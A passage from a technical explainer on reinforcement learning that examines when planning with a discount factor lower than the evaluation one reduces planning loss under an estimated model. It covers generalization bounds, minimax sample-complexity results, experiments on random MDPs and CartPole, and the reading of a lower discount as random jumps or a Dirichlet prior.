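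Arumugam and colleagues generalized the middle part of this argument. For any restricted set of policies, the planning loss is at most the value lost by leaving out the best policy, plus twice the largest error in the estimated value of any policy in the set. Adding policies to the set can reduce the value lost, but it can only increase the largest error. Lowering the discount factor is one way to restrict the set. Arumugam and colleagues also tried restricting it to policies that act at random a fixed share of the time, and to policies with a simpler representation.

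### How much horizon the bound allows

If we treat c as constant, H − h + 2h²c is smallest at h = 1/(4c), where it equals H − h/2. For example, suppose a problem has ten states and two actions, with γ_eval = 0.99 and δ = 0.05. If we cautiously replace the size of Π(γ) with its maximum, 1,024, the logarithm is ln(819,200) ≈ 13.6, so c = √(13.6/(2n)) and the best h is about √n/10.4. Because the best h grows with √n, the agent needs four times as much data to double its planning horizon.

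| Samples of each action in each state | Best effective horizon h | Guidance discount factor | Bound on the loss (largest possible loss: 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 109 | 1 | 0 | 99.5 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.67 | 98.5 |
| 10,900 | 10 | 0.90 | 95 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 0.97 | 85 |
| 1,090,000 | 100 | 0.99 | 50 |

With fewer than 109 samples of every action in every state, the bound is lowest when the plan considers only the immediate reward. An effective horizon of 10 needs nearly 11,000 samples, and even then the bound allows a loss of 95 out of 100. The cautious count of 1,024 policies explains only part of this requirement. With 20 policies, the number from the simulation at γ = 0.99, an effective horizon of 10 still needs about 7,700 samples.

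Jiang and colleagues' experiments, which the next section describes, had about 2.5 to 25 samples of each action in each state, and the best guidance discount factors averaged between 0.4 and 0.65. With so few samples, the bound is lowest at a discount factor of 0 and is close to or above 100 everywhere. Theorem 2 therefore explains the shape of the effect, including why the best horizon grows with the amount of data, but not its size. It also can't settle whether a shorter horizon helps in a given problem, because an upper bound can be lowest at an intermediate horizon when the loss itself is not. In the version of stay-or-gamble where the gamble's reward comes first, shortening the horizon caused the mistake, which is compatible with a bound of 95 or more.

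H − h is also a worst case for the loss from the short horizon. In the original stay-or-gamble problem, it is 95 for the planner at 0.8, but the actual loss was 18.8 when p was 0.6 and zero when p was 0.2. In a 2016 paper on shallow planning, Jiang and colleagues identify properties of the rewards and transitions that limit this loss.

The size of the policy set, which Jiang and colleagues present as the new element in their bound, matters little in small problems. In the ten-state example, going from one policy to 1,024 raises c by a factor of about 1.4, while going from h = 1 to h = 100 raises h² by a factor of 10,000. Most of the benefit of a short horizon in the bound therefore comes from smaller values and from fewer steps over which errors add up, not from avoiding overfitting by choosing among fewer policies. In the stay-or-gamble problem, the shorter horizon made a difference even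 though both policies are in Π(γ) at 0.8 as well as at 0.99. The size of the set can matter more in larger problems. With 1,000 states and two actions, going from one policy to all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would raise c about eightfold.

### When the agent must also estimate the rewards

The counting argument works only if the rewards are known. If they could vary along with the transitions, any policy could be optimal at any discount factor, even 0, so lowering γ would not rule any out. Theorem 3 of Jiang and colleagues covers an agent that estimates both rewards and transitions, and uses Rademacher complexity instead of the count.

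This quantity measures how well a class of functions can fit pure noise. Take the n samples of one action in one state, each consisting of a reward and a next state. A policy gives each sample a number, the reward plus γ times the value of the next state under that policy. Now give each sample a random sign, +1 or −1, by tossing a coin. Multiply each number by its sign, average over the samples, and find the policy for which this average is highest. The Rademacher complexity is the mean of that highest average over many rounds of coin tosses. It is large if, for almost any pattern of signs, some policy happens to match it. Writing K for the largest complexity over all states and actions, the bound is

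planning loss ≤ (H − h) + 2h·( 2K + 3h√( ln(4|S||A|/δ) / (2n) ) ).

Theorem 3 would have the same trade-off as Theorem 2 if K increased with γ. Jiang and colleagues could not prove that it does and left the proof to future work, but when they computed K for 10,000 random problems, with 2 to 20 samples of each action in each state, it rose steadily with γ. An agent also cannot compute K from its data, because K depends on the values of policies in the true environment.

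In the ten-state example, the more general theorem doesn't give a tighter bound than Theorem 2. Even if K were zero, its bound on the loss from using the estimated model would be about 2.2 times as large as Theorem 2's with all 1,024 policies.

### Is planning at the true discount factor already optimal?

Theorem 2 suggests that an agent with limited data should plan with a shorter horizon, but other research suggests that doing so may gain little. In the worst case, certainty-equivalence planning at the evaluation discount factor can need about as few samples as any method could. Azar and colleagues showed in 2013 that this number is about H³/ε² for each action in each state, ignoring constants and logarithms, if the target planning loss ε is small enough. On the hardest problem of a given size, shortening the horizon therefore cannot reduce the number of samples needed by more than a constant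 or logarithmic factor.

Later work extended the guarantee to larger losses and smaller samples. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, proved it for losses up to √H and for any algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy in the estimated model. Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, covered all possible losses but changed the method slightly, either by adding tiny random amounts to the rewards before planning or by picking the lowest-numbered action among those that look almost best. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs*, proved that these changes are unnecessary.

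The table gives the range of each guarantee for ten states and an effective horizon of 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Guarantee | Largest loss covered | Samples of each action in each state needed for that loss |
|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues | 3.2 | 100,000 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 10 | 10,000 |
| Li and colleagues | 100 | 100 |

These results also show that Theorem 2 overstates the cost of the estimated model. That cost grows as h² in Theorem 2 but only as h^1.5 in the sharper analyses. If we keep the cost of the short horizon and substitute the sharper rate, the bound becomes

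planning loss ≤ (H − h) + κ√(h³/n),

where κ stands for the constants and logarithms. It is lowest at h = n/(2.25κ²), so the best horizon now grows in proportion to the data instead of its square root. At that point the bound equals H − h/3. When the best h reaches the full horizon H, the bound is still two-thirds of H. So if there is enough data to guarantee a loss below two-thirds of the maximum, the best horizon in the bound is the full one. Theorem 2 behaves the same way, except that the threshold is one half, as the last row of the earlier table shows. Neither bound supports a shorter horizon once it guarantees a moderately good plan.

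This is a serious objection to using the bounds to argue for short horizons, but it doesn't show that short horizons don't help. The guarantees describe performance on the hardest problem and ignore constant factors, so two planners can both be optimal in this sense even if one loses three times as much as the other on every problem a designer cares about.

The objection is also weakest where data are scarce. Li and colleagues point out that with fewer than about H samples of each action in each state, no method can do better than a random guess in the worst case. For an effective horizon of 100, that means about 100 samples, again ignoring logarithms. An agent with five samples of each action is far below this threshold, so we cannot use worst-case theory to tell a good planner from a bad one. But most problems are easier than the worst case, and in those the choice of horizon can matter,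 as it did in the stay-or-gamble problem with only five trials.

Even in worst-case theory, a finite horizon can be better than the full one if the evaluation has no discounting. Suppose we judge a policy by its average reward per step over an unlimited future, in a problem where no action can trap the agent permanently. (This excludes stay-or-gamble, where a lost gamble lasts forever.) The difficulty of these problems depends on the span, which is roughly how much total reward an agent following the best policy loses by starting in the worst state instead of the best one. The best achievable loss per step is about √(span/n).

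Certainty-equivalence planning, which here means maximizing the average reward in the estimated model, does not always achieve the best rate. Zurek and Chen show that its loss also depends on the span in the estimated model, which can be much larger than the true span, and that this dependence is unavoidable in some problems. Planning with a discount factor suited to the true span does achieve the best rate, but the agent usually doesn't know that span and can't estimate it reliably from a reasonable amount of data.

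*Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (Zurek and Chen, 2025) gives an algorithm that doesn't need to know the span. With n samples of each action in each state, the algorithm plans with several effective horizons, the powers of two between √n and n. It uses the same data to compute a lower bound on each resulting policy's true average reward, then keeps the policy with the highest lower bound. This achieves the best rate up to logarithmic factors. When n is 10,000, the horizons run from 128 to 8,192 steps. They are short only compared with an unlimited future, and they grow with the data, so the result doesn't support planning five steps ahead when the evaluation horizon is 100.

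## In which problems does a shorter horizon help, and in which does it hurt?

To go beyond worst-case bounds, Jiang and colleagues measured the planning loss on small problems that they created at random.

### Random problems with little data

Jiang and colleagues created 1,000 MDPs with ten states, two actions and an evaluation discount factor of 0.99. Each action could lead to five randomly chosen states with random probabilities, and its average reward was a random number between 0 and 1. The agent's data were 5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories of ten steps, each starting in a random state and continuing with random actions. The agent estimated the rewards and transitions from these data, and for an action it had never tried, it assumed a reward of 0.5 and an equal chance of reaching every state. The researchers then planned with eleven guidance discount factors from 0 to 0.99 and recorded which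 gave the smallest loss. They repeated this for 1,000 data sets of each size in every MDP.

The best discount factor averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. Those averages correspond to an effective horizon of two or three steps in a problem judged over 100 steps. An average near 0.5 is weak evidence that the short horizon mattered, because Jiang and colleagues picked at random when several discount factors lost equally little. A problem in which the discount factor made no difference would therefore contribute 0.5 on average. The rise with more data is more informative, and it appeared in almost every problem as well as in the average.

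The loss curves are stronger evidence. In the problem that Jiang and colleagues present as characteristic, the loss first fell and then rose as the discount factor increased, with its lowest point well below 0.99. With more data, the lowest point moved to a higher discount factor. In a separate test, the agent knew the rewards and had 2 to 20 samples of each action in each state. As the discount factor rose, the value of the chosen policy in the estimated model kept increasing, while its value in the true environment increased and then fell. Overfitting produces the same pattern in supervised learning. The rise in estimated value is partly guaranteed, because a planner at 0.99 maximizes exactly the estimated value that the test records, so the important finding is the fall in true value.

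No single discount factor worked well for every amount of data. Across 10,000 random problems, a discount factor of 0.3 did relatively badly when data were plentiful, and 0.99 did badly when they were scarce. But the average losses were at most about 4, in problems where a policy can be worth up to 100.

Short horizons also do well in random problems. The rewards are unrelated to where an action leads, so an agent that always takes the higher immediate reward earns 2/3 per step on average, compared with 1/2 for acting at random. Looking further ahead can add only a little. Lefebvre and Durand measured the loss from short horizons in similar random problems, with three possible next states per action instead of five. Even with a perfect model, ignoring the future entirely lost at most about 4% of the achievable value on average. Because the loss is so small, a short horizon doesn't need to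 remove much model error to be worthwhile.

### Tree search with an accurate simulator

Too few samples can also hurt a planner whose model is accurate. UCT, the tree search described earlier, plans from a limited sample of simulated futures rather than from the model itself. Jiang and colleagues tested it on RockSample, a standard benchmark in which a rover decides which rocks to collect without knowing for certain which are valuable. They gave UCT 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated trajectories per decision and varied the search depth up to 20 steps. They also tuned how much UCT explores at each depth, so that a poor setting would not distort the comparison.

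Reward was highest at an intermediate depth for every budget, and the best depth grew with the budget. Every depth received the same number of trajectories, so deeper searches took more computation, yet those beyond the best depth got less reward.

Episodes in RockSample usually last hundreds of steps, and searching that far ahead would have taken Jiang and colleagues too much computation. Their experiment therefore compares short horizons with even shorter ones and doesn't include a planner that uses the full horizon.

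### What a short horizon costs when the model is right

Both experiments also involve sampling error. With an exact model, the only loss comes from the short horizon, and Jiang and colleagues (2016) identify two properties of the problem that limit that loss.

The value-function variation, κ, is the largest difference in value between any two states. Each state's value is computed at the guidance discount factor, for the policy that is optimal at that discount factor. If κ is small, it hardly matters which state the agent ends up in.

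The action variation measures how much the agent's choice affects where it goes next. We compute the total variation distance between the next-state probabilities of every two actions in the same state, and call the largest distance d. (The paper uses a measure twice as large.) If d is 0, actions have no effect on the next state, and if d is 1, some state has two actions that never lead to the same next state.

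If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is

loss from the short horizon ≤ (H − h) × (κ/h) × d / (1 − γ_eval(1−d)),

where H and h are the effective horizons of the evaluation and guidance discount factors, as before. Both fractions lie between 0 and 1. The bound therefore improves on the H − h of the previous section to the extent that the states have similar values or the actions have similar effects.

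The proof, as Lefebvre and Durand restate it, starts from the fact that a policy's value at γ_eval equals its value at γ plus a correction for each later step k. The correction is (γ_eval − γ)γ_eval^(k−1) times the expected value, at γ, of the state the agent has reached by then. The planner's policy has the highest value at γ, so it can do worse than another policy only through the corrections, by reaching worse states later. After k steps, the state probabilities of two policies differ by at most 1 − (1−d)ᵏ in total variation distance. The difference in expected value is at most that distance times κ, and adding up all the steps gives the bound.

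An umbrella seller who decides each morning how many umbrellas to take out has an action variation of zero if unsold stock carries no cost and only the weather changes. Planning a month ahead can't improve on choosing the best number for today. A taxi driver has a value-function variation of zero if every drop-off point offers equally good next fares. The choice of fare affects where the driver goes, but the best-paid fare now is also the best choice in the long run.

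The action variation d has to be extremely small to reduce the bound much. At an evaluation discount factor of 0.99, the last fraction is 0.92 when d is 0.1, 0.50 when d is 0.01, and 0.09 when d is 0.001. Even if actions only slightly influence the next state, their effects can accumulate over 100 steps into a large difference in where the agent ends up. By contrast, the bound is directly proportional to the value-function variation.

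For example, suppose a factory's old machine earns 0.5 per step. Replacing it earns nothing for five steps, then 0.6 per step forever. At a discount factor of 0.99, replacing the machine is worth 57.1 and keeping it is worth 50. A planner at 0.9 values replacing it at 3.5 and keeping it at 5, so it keeps the old machine and loses 7.1. The least valuable state at 0.9 is the one just after the replacement starts, worth 3.9, and the most valuable is the new machine, worth 6. So κ is 2.1, about a fifth of the largest possible difference, 10. The actions lead to different states, so d is 1. The bound on the loss is 18.6, compared with 90 from H − h alone.

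In the stay-or-gamble problem, the two properties don't improve the bound, even though the short horizon caused no loss when p was 0.2. One state gives the highest reward forever and another gives none, so κ has its largest possible value, and d is 1. Both κ and d describe the most extreme states and actions, so they don't reflect how easy the agent's own decision is.

### Adding an imperfect model

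Lefebvre and Durand extend this bound to an agent whose model is wrong. They measure the loss at the Blackwell discount factor. The optimal policy no longer changes above that factor, so planning further ahead with a wrong model can only add variance.

They also refine the action variation by counting only the states in which two policies disagree. Let d₁ be the action variation over the states where the best short-horizon and long-horizon policies differ. Let d₂ be the same quantity for the short-horizon policies computed from the true and the estimated model. Write f(d) for the last fraction in the bound above, with the Blackwell discount factor in place of γ_eval, and let H be the Blackwell effective horizon. Then

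planning loss ≤ κ × (H − h)/h × [f(d₁) + f(d₂)] + ε̂ × H/h,

where ε̂ is the loss that the wrong model causes at the planner's own discount factor. The term with d₁ is the bias, and the other two make up the variance.

The 2015 bound, in the same notation, is (H − h) + ε̂. The new bound has a smaller first part but multiplies ε̂ by H/h. Rearranging the two shows that the new one is tighter when

ε̂ + κ[f(d₁) + f(d₂)] ≤ h.

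The condition holds when the model is fairly good and the states have similar values. In the machine problem, h is 10 for the planner with a discount factor of 0.9. Since f is never more than 1, the second term is at most 4.2. Choosing wrongly at that discount factor loses at most 1.5, so the condition holds however wrong the model is. In Lefebvre and Durand's random problems, the new bound was tighter in at least roughly 80% of cases at every discount factor, with between 1 and 50 samples of each action in each state.

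Lefebvre and Durand acknowledge that an agent can't calculate ε̂ or κ without access to the true environment, so the bound is more useful for judging a type of problem in advance. In their example, a recommender system should consider only the next response if each recommendation doesn't affect how users respond to later recommendations.

### When the agent can't see the whole state

Many real agents don't observe the full state. Lefebvre and Durand argue that such agents have more reason to plan over a short horizon. They took 10,000 random problems with ten states each and merged the states into 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 groups, so that the agent observed only which group it was in. They then treated each group as a state of a smaller MDP, assuming the agent was equally likely to be in any state in the group.

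As states were merged into fewer groups, the Blackwell discount factor tended to fall, and so did the bias of planning with a low discount factor. Merging averages the states' values and the effects of the actions, which makes the groups more alike than the original states. Lefebvre and Durand prove that merging can't increase the action variation. The value-function variation also shrinks if the policy that uses only the observations does well in the original problem. In the simulations, that policy did badly at high discount factors, so the value-function variation sometimes grew.

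With a single group, the smaller MDP has only one state. Actions can't change the state, so considering only the immediate reward is optimal and a short horizon introduces no bias. This needn't hold in the original problem. Suppose an agent can be poor or rich without seeing which. Saving pays 0 when poor and 0.9 when rich, and the agent is rich at the next step. Spending pays 0.4 when poor and 1 when rich, and the agent is poor at the next step. Averaged over the two states, spending pays 0.7 and saving pays 0.45, so spending is optimal in the one-state MDP at every discount factor. In the original problem, an agent that always spends soon earns 0.4 per step, less than half of the best achievable 0.9, which it would earn by always saving.

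Lefebvre and Durand also ran an experiment in which the agent acts in the original environment. They trained agents on CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, using PPO, a common method that learns a policy from experience without a model. They tried five discount factors from 0 to 0.98, with sensors that were either exact or had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 1. They trained ten agents for each of the 15 combinations and tested each agent in 100 new episodes.

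With exact sensors, the highest discount factor did best. With moderate noise, some shorter horizons did better than the longest one, and with strong noise no agent learned the task. Lefebvre and Durand suggest that the noise lowered the Blackwell discount factor. But they didn't measure the Blackwell discount factor in this task, and a lower discount factor may instead have helped by making learning from noisy data more stable.

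### Errors about things the agent can't control

Some parts of the environment are hard to predict but don't depend on the agent at all. A hospital that allocates beds in a pandemic can't control how many patients arrive, and a streaming service can't control the social trends that change its users' tastes. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP*, call these outside influences inputs. They study an agent that knows exactly how its own actions work but has a wrong model of how the inputs change. Their bound on the planning loss is

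(H − h) + (h − 1) × E × D,

where E is the largest error in the predicted probabilities of the next input, added up over all inputs. D is the largest distance between two inputs, which measures how differently they affect rewards and later states.

When h is 1, the agent considers only the immediate reward, and the second term disappears. A hospital that plans this way can't be misled by a bad forecast of the epidemic, but it also won't free any beds before a wave arrives. The first term, the same worst case as in the 2015 bound, accounts for that loss. If D is small, the inputs have little effect on rewards or states, so a bad forecast does little harm at any horizon. A short horizon is therefore most attractive when the inputs matter, the forecasts are poor and the agent could do little to prepare.

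### Amount and spread of the data

The same environment can favour different horizons depending on how the agent's data was collected. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) tested this in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that estimate values directly from recorded transitions instead of planning in a model. For these agents, lowering the discount factor acts much like penalising large value estimates.

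The environments were random 4×4 grids, in which the agent could move to a neighbouring square or stay. One randomly chosen square had an average reward of 1, and the others had average rewards between −0.5 and 0.5. In most of the tests, the agent estimated the values of a fixed policy that acted at random. The error was the distance between these estimates and the true values at a discount factor of 0.99, averaged over 1,000 grids.

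Amit and colleagues tested one to eight trajectories of 50 steps and found that a discount factor below 0.99 gave much better estimates when there were few trajectories. Low discount factors shrink all the estimates, which could bring them closer to the truth without improving any decision. The researchers therefore also checked how well the estimates ranked the states, and the results were similar.

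They then varied how evenly the data covered the grid, using 400 transitions each time. A lower discount factor helped more when coverage was more even. They had predicted this because its penalty on a state is proportional to how often that state appears in the data, so rarely seen states, where the estimates are worst, receive almost no correction. But an ordinary penalty on large estimates, which doesn't depend on how often a state appears, also helped more with even data, so the weighting can't be the whole explanation.

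Amit and colleagues also varied the mixing time, which is roughly how many steps the agent takes to forget where it started, from 1.5 to 24. Lower discount factors helped more when mixing was slow. They suggest this is because two short trajectories then cover only part of the grid, so the estimates vary more from sample to sample. But slow mixing can also make a short horizon more harmful, because a bad move keeps the agent in a bad region for longer. They cite a 2001 result by Kakade that a lower discount factor introduces less bias when mixing is fast, if the agent is judged by its average reward. The experiment measured only the accuracy of the estimates for a fixed policy, so it did not capture this harm.

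Another test measured the quality of the learned policy. The agent went through five rounds of collecting data, estimating values and improving its policy. With eight ten-step trajectories per round, its total loss over the 16 squares was 58 at a discount factor of 0.99. Lowering the discount factor to 0.81 reduced the loss to 52. Adding an ordinary penalty on large estimates while keeping the discount factor at 0.99 reduced the loss to 50, and combining the penalty with a discount factor around 0.93 reduced it to 47. A designer who can control overfitting in other ways may therefore not need to lower the discount factor as much.

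Amit and colleagues found similar effects in simulated robots whose value estimates came from neural networks. A four-legged robot did best with a discount factor of 0.8 after 100,000 steps of experience, but about 0.99 after 200,000 steps. The results varied widely between robots, and the researchers advise testing different discount factors for each environment and amount of data.

### Delayed reward and early sacrifice

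The experiments above mostly used problems in which a good reward is never far away. A ten-state random problem has no long chains of states to cross, and in a 4×4 grid the goal is at most six moves from any square. The results look different when a good reward is distant and a small one is close.

Suppose an agent can get a reward of 0.1 per step by standing still, or walk k steps without reward to a place that gives 1 per step forever. Walking is better when γᵏ exceeds 0.1, where γ is the discount factor. The table shows the lowest discount factor at which an agent with a perfect model walks, and the value, measured at a discount factor of 0.99, that an agent loses by standing still.

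| Steps to the better place | Lowest discount factor that works | Its effective horizon | Value lost by standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 | 2.7 | 85.1 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 4.9 | 80.4 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 9.2 | 71.8 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 22.2 | 50.5 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 43.9 | 26.6 |

A planner with a discount factor of 0.65, the top of the range that did best on average in the random problems, would walk five steps but not six. As the discount factor falls, the loss stays at zero down to the value in the table, then jumps to its full size. More data don't reduce the loss, because the model is already exact.

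If the distant reward is the only one in the environment and every move works as intended, any discount factor above 0 makes the agent take the shortest path, so distance alone doesn't cause this failure. But lowering the discount factor shrinks the present value of the distant reward, which in this case makes the agent more sensitive to model errors. At a discount factor of 0.8, a single reward of 1 that is 50 steps away is worth about 0.000014 now, and a model that wrongly credits a nearby state with a reward of 0.0001 would lead the agent there instead. At 0.99, the distant reward is worth 0.61, and the same mistake would have no effect.

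Infrequent rewards can still fall within a short horizon. In Petrik and Scherrer's Tetris experiment, the best discount factors correspond to effective horizons of six to eight moves, long enough to clear two or three lines.

A short horizon can also favour risk. Suppose a shortcut takes 3 steps and reaches the goal half the time, while a safe route takes 10 steps and always succeeds. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and failing gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the shortcut is worth 0.49 and the safe route 0.90. At 0.8, the values are 0.26 and 0.11, so the planner takes the shortcut, even if the model's 50% chance of failure is exactly right. The planner prefers the safe route only when the discount factor is above 0.906.

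Early sacrifices cause the same difficulty even when they are brief. In the machine problem, the factory gives up only five steps of production, but a planner needs a discount factor above 0.964, an effective horizon of 28 steps, before it replaces the machine. This is because the benefit is small, 0.1 per step, and takes a long time to make up for the 2.5 lost. Maintenance, training and exploration often have this form.

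CartPole is a similar case, although it gives a reward at every step. The reward is 1 for every push until the pole falls, so an agent with a discount factor of 0 has no reason to prefer one push to another. One push is better than another only if it keeps the pole up longer.

A single decision like this can determine how long a horizon the whole problem needs. Lefebvre and Durand point out that it is easy to construct an MDP in which a few states push the Blackwell discount factor very high. A planner with one discount factor must then either use a long horizon everywhere, including states where it only adds model error, or use a short one and make the wrong decision in those few states.

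## What does a lower discount factor do to the model being planned in?

A lower discount factor shortens the horizon equally in every state, including states where the model is accurate. A planner that lowers its discount factor picks the same policy as one that keeps the evaluation discount factor but plans in an altered model, in which every action has the same chance of failing and sending the agent somewhere else.

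### A jump that no action influences

Let Q(s,a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The value V(s′) of a next state s′ is the highest Q available there. A planner at the evaluation discount factor γ_eval solves

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ_eval Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′),

where R is the immediate reward, T is the model's probability of each next state, and the sum runs over all next states. Now suppose that the action works as the model predicts with probability 1−ε. Otherwise the agent jumps to a state drawn from a distribution v, which is the same for every action in every state. The equation becomes

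Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ_eval(1−ε) Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′) + γ_eval ε Σ v(s′) V(s′).

The last term doesn't depend on s or a, so it adds the same amount to the reward at every step whatever the agent does, and it can't affect which policy is best. Without it, the equation is the one for planning in the original model with a discount factor of (1−ε)γ_eval.

Planning with a guidance discount factor γ is equivalent to planning with γ_eval in a world where each step has a probability ε = 1 − γ/γ_eval of a jump that no action influences. For example, if γ_eval is 0.99, planning at γ = 0.9 produces the same policy as planning at 0.99 with a 9.1% chance of a jump at each step, or about one jump every 11 steps.

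Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for jumps that are equally likely to land in any state. Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization*, extended the proof to any fixed distribution of landing states. The jump can also end the process, as in Derman's reading of discounting. *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* (2026) represents that ending as a fictitious state with no reward. A guidance discount factor of 0 makes ε equal to 1, so the agent jumps at every step and its choices affect only the immediate reward, as in a contextual bandit.

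In the stay-or-gamble problem, with an estimated p of 0.6, the planner at 0.99 gambled and the planner at 0.8 stayed. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 corresponds to an ε of about 0.19. If the jump always returns the agent to the starting state and we plan at 0.99, staying is still worth 100, but gambling is worth 96 instead of 118.8. Gambling is worth less because a jump ends a successful gamble after about five steps, and the agent then has to spend another step without reward to gamble again. The landing state changes the values but not the best policy. For example, if the jump led to the winning state instead, staying would be worth 195 and gambling 194.8.

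The equivalence covers only the best policy. In the altered model, a policy's value at γ_eval is

V_γ(s) + m × (average of V_γ over the landing states), where m = (γ_eval − γ)/(1 − γ_eval).

Here V_γ is the policy's value in the original model at the lower discount factor, and m is 9 when 0.9 replaces 0.99. The policy that is best at γ has the highest V_γ in every state, so it is also best in the altered model. The ranking of other policies can differ. Suppose policy A has a V_γ of 5 from the starting state and 2 on average over the landing states, while policy B has 4 and 3. A is better at the lower discount factor, but in the altered model A is worth 23 and B is worth 31. A planner whose options don't include the best policy may therefore choose differently in the two cases.

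### Caution about the wrong things

*On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the optimal value at a lower discount factor equals a pessimistic value, meaning the value the agent can count on if the worst model in a set is the true one. One way to understand this is to suppose, in the formula above, that the jump always lands in the state that is worst for the chosen policy. The average over the landing states then becomes the lowest V_γ of any state. The policy that is best at γ has the highest V_γ in every state, so its lowest value is at least as high as any other policy's. The policy that is best at 0.9 is therefore also best for a planner at 0.99 that expects the worst possible jump in 9.1% of steps.

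This caution is the same for every action, however well the agent knows it. In the reversed version of stay-or-gamble, where the safe action pays only after two steps, the planner at 0.99 valued the gamble at 80 and the safe action at 98. Adding the jump back to the start that corresponds to planning at 0.8 leaves the gamble at 80, since the agent can gamble again at once. The safe action falls to 64, because the agent has to restart the two-step wait after every jump. The jumps reduce only the value of the safe action, even though the gamble is the uncertain part of the model.

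### A prior that grows with the data

A designer can make estimates from a small sample less erratic by adding invented observations. If an action succeeded in all three trials, its estimated probability of success is 1. Adding one invented success and one invented failure lowers the estimate to 0.8. A Dirichlet prior of size A does the same for an action with several possible next states, adding A invented observations in total. With n real observations, the corrected estimate is a weighted average of the real and invented frequencies, with a weight of A/(n+A) on the invented ones.

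The altered model is a mixture of this kind with weight ε. Rathnam and colleagues set A/(n+A) equal to 1 − γ/γ_eval and solve for A, which gives

A = n(γ_eval − γ)/γ.

The table applies this formula for an evaluation discount factor of 0.99.

| Guidance discount factor | Weight of the invented observations | Invented, if 10 real observations | Invented, if 1,000 real observations |
|---|---|---|---|
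| 0.9 | 9.1% | 1 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 19% | 2.4 | 238 |
| 0.5 | 49% | 9.8 | 980 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 23 | 2,300 |

In Jiang and colleagues' random problems, the discount factors that did best on average ranged from 0.4 to 0.65. Using 0.65 is equivalent to adding about half an invented observation for every real one, and using 0.4 is equivalent to adding about one and a half.

An ordinary prior has a fixed size, so its weight shrinks as evidence accumulates. Ten invented observations have a weight of 50% against 10 real ones and 1% against 1,000. The prior implied by a lower discount factor keeps the same weight however much data there is. Rathnam and colleagues describe this as stronger regularization of the actions with more data. The weight is the same for every action, but well-sampled actions need much less correction.

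For example, suppose a problem has ten states, and an action leads to one of them 80% of the time and to another 20%. We measure the model's error as the sum of the squared errors in its next-state probabilities. With 10 observations, the expected error is 0.032. Mixing in a uniform distribution with 9.1% of the weight reduces it slightly, to 0.031. With 1,000 observations, the expected error is 0.00032, and the same mixing raises it to 0.0051, about 16 times as much.

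The size of the implied prior depends partly on interpretation, because more than one altered model gives the same policy. Jiang and colleagues' proof uses a model in which every action usually does nothing. As a prior, this model adds about 24 invented observations for every real one when the discount factor drops from 0.99 to 0.8, compared with 0.24 for the common jump. Its invented observations also differ from state to state. In both readings, the number of invented observations is proportional to the number of real ones, so an action the agent has never tried gets none. A lower discount factor therefore does nothing to correct the default the designer assumed for that action.

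### Choosing the strength for each action

Since each action has its own amount of data, Rathnam and colleagues set ε separately for each action in each state. They choose the value that minimizes the expected squared error when the mixing distribution is uniform over the N states:

ε* = K/(K + n), where K = Σ T(1−T) / Σ (1/N − T)².

Both sums run over the possible next states, and T is the true probability of reaching each one. The numerator of K measures how much the outcomes vary, and so how noisy a small sample is. The denominator measures how far the true distribution is from uniform, and so how much bias the mixing introduces.

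The formula for ε* has the same form as the weight A/(n+A), so the remedy is a prior with K invented observations. K depends on how the action behaves, not on how often the agent has tried it. An action that always has the same outcome has K = 0 and needs no correction, since one observation is enough to learn it. The 80/20 action above has K = 0.55, and an action equally likely to lead to any of five of the ten states has K = 8. The table compares the resulting weights with the constant weight of a lower discount factor.

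| Observations | Planning at 0.9 instead of 0.99 | Remedy, 80/20 action | Remedy, five equally likely outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 5.2% | 44% |
| 100 | 9.1% | 0.5% | 7.4% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 0.06% | 0.8% |

Lowering the discount factor more for actions with less data isn't equivalent to the remedy. The proof of equivalence needs the bonus from the jumps to be the same for every action, so that we can drop it, but if ε varies, so does the bonus. A separate discount factor for each action treats a rarely tried action as one that may end the process with no further reward. This makes the action look bad when rewards are positive and good when they are negative. The remedy instead pulls the action's value towards the average value of all states, which can raise or lower it. The remedy is therefore not a form of pessimism, and *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo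 and colleagues, 2024) points out that guarantees proved for pessimistic methods don't apply to it.

The designer also doesn't know T, which the formula for K requires. Substituting the observed frequencies for T fails when an action has been observed only once. The observed outcome then looks certain, K comes out as 0, and the action gets no correction, although its estimate is the least reliable. In their experiments, Rathnam and colleagues instead drew many plausible values of T given the data and chose the ε with the lowest average error over those draws.

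### Tests on uneven data

Rathnam and colleagues predicted in 2021 that a lower discount factor would do worse than a prior when the data were uneven, but their tests did not clearly show this. They used three small problems: a densely connected grid, a walk along a cliff, and a corridor with a small reward at one end and a large one at the other. They made the data uneven by taking some of the actions from the optimal policy and by restricting where the trajectories started. In the corridor, no correction helped once enough of the data came from the optimal policy. Lower error in the transition probabilities also did not consistently go with lower planning loss.

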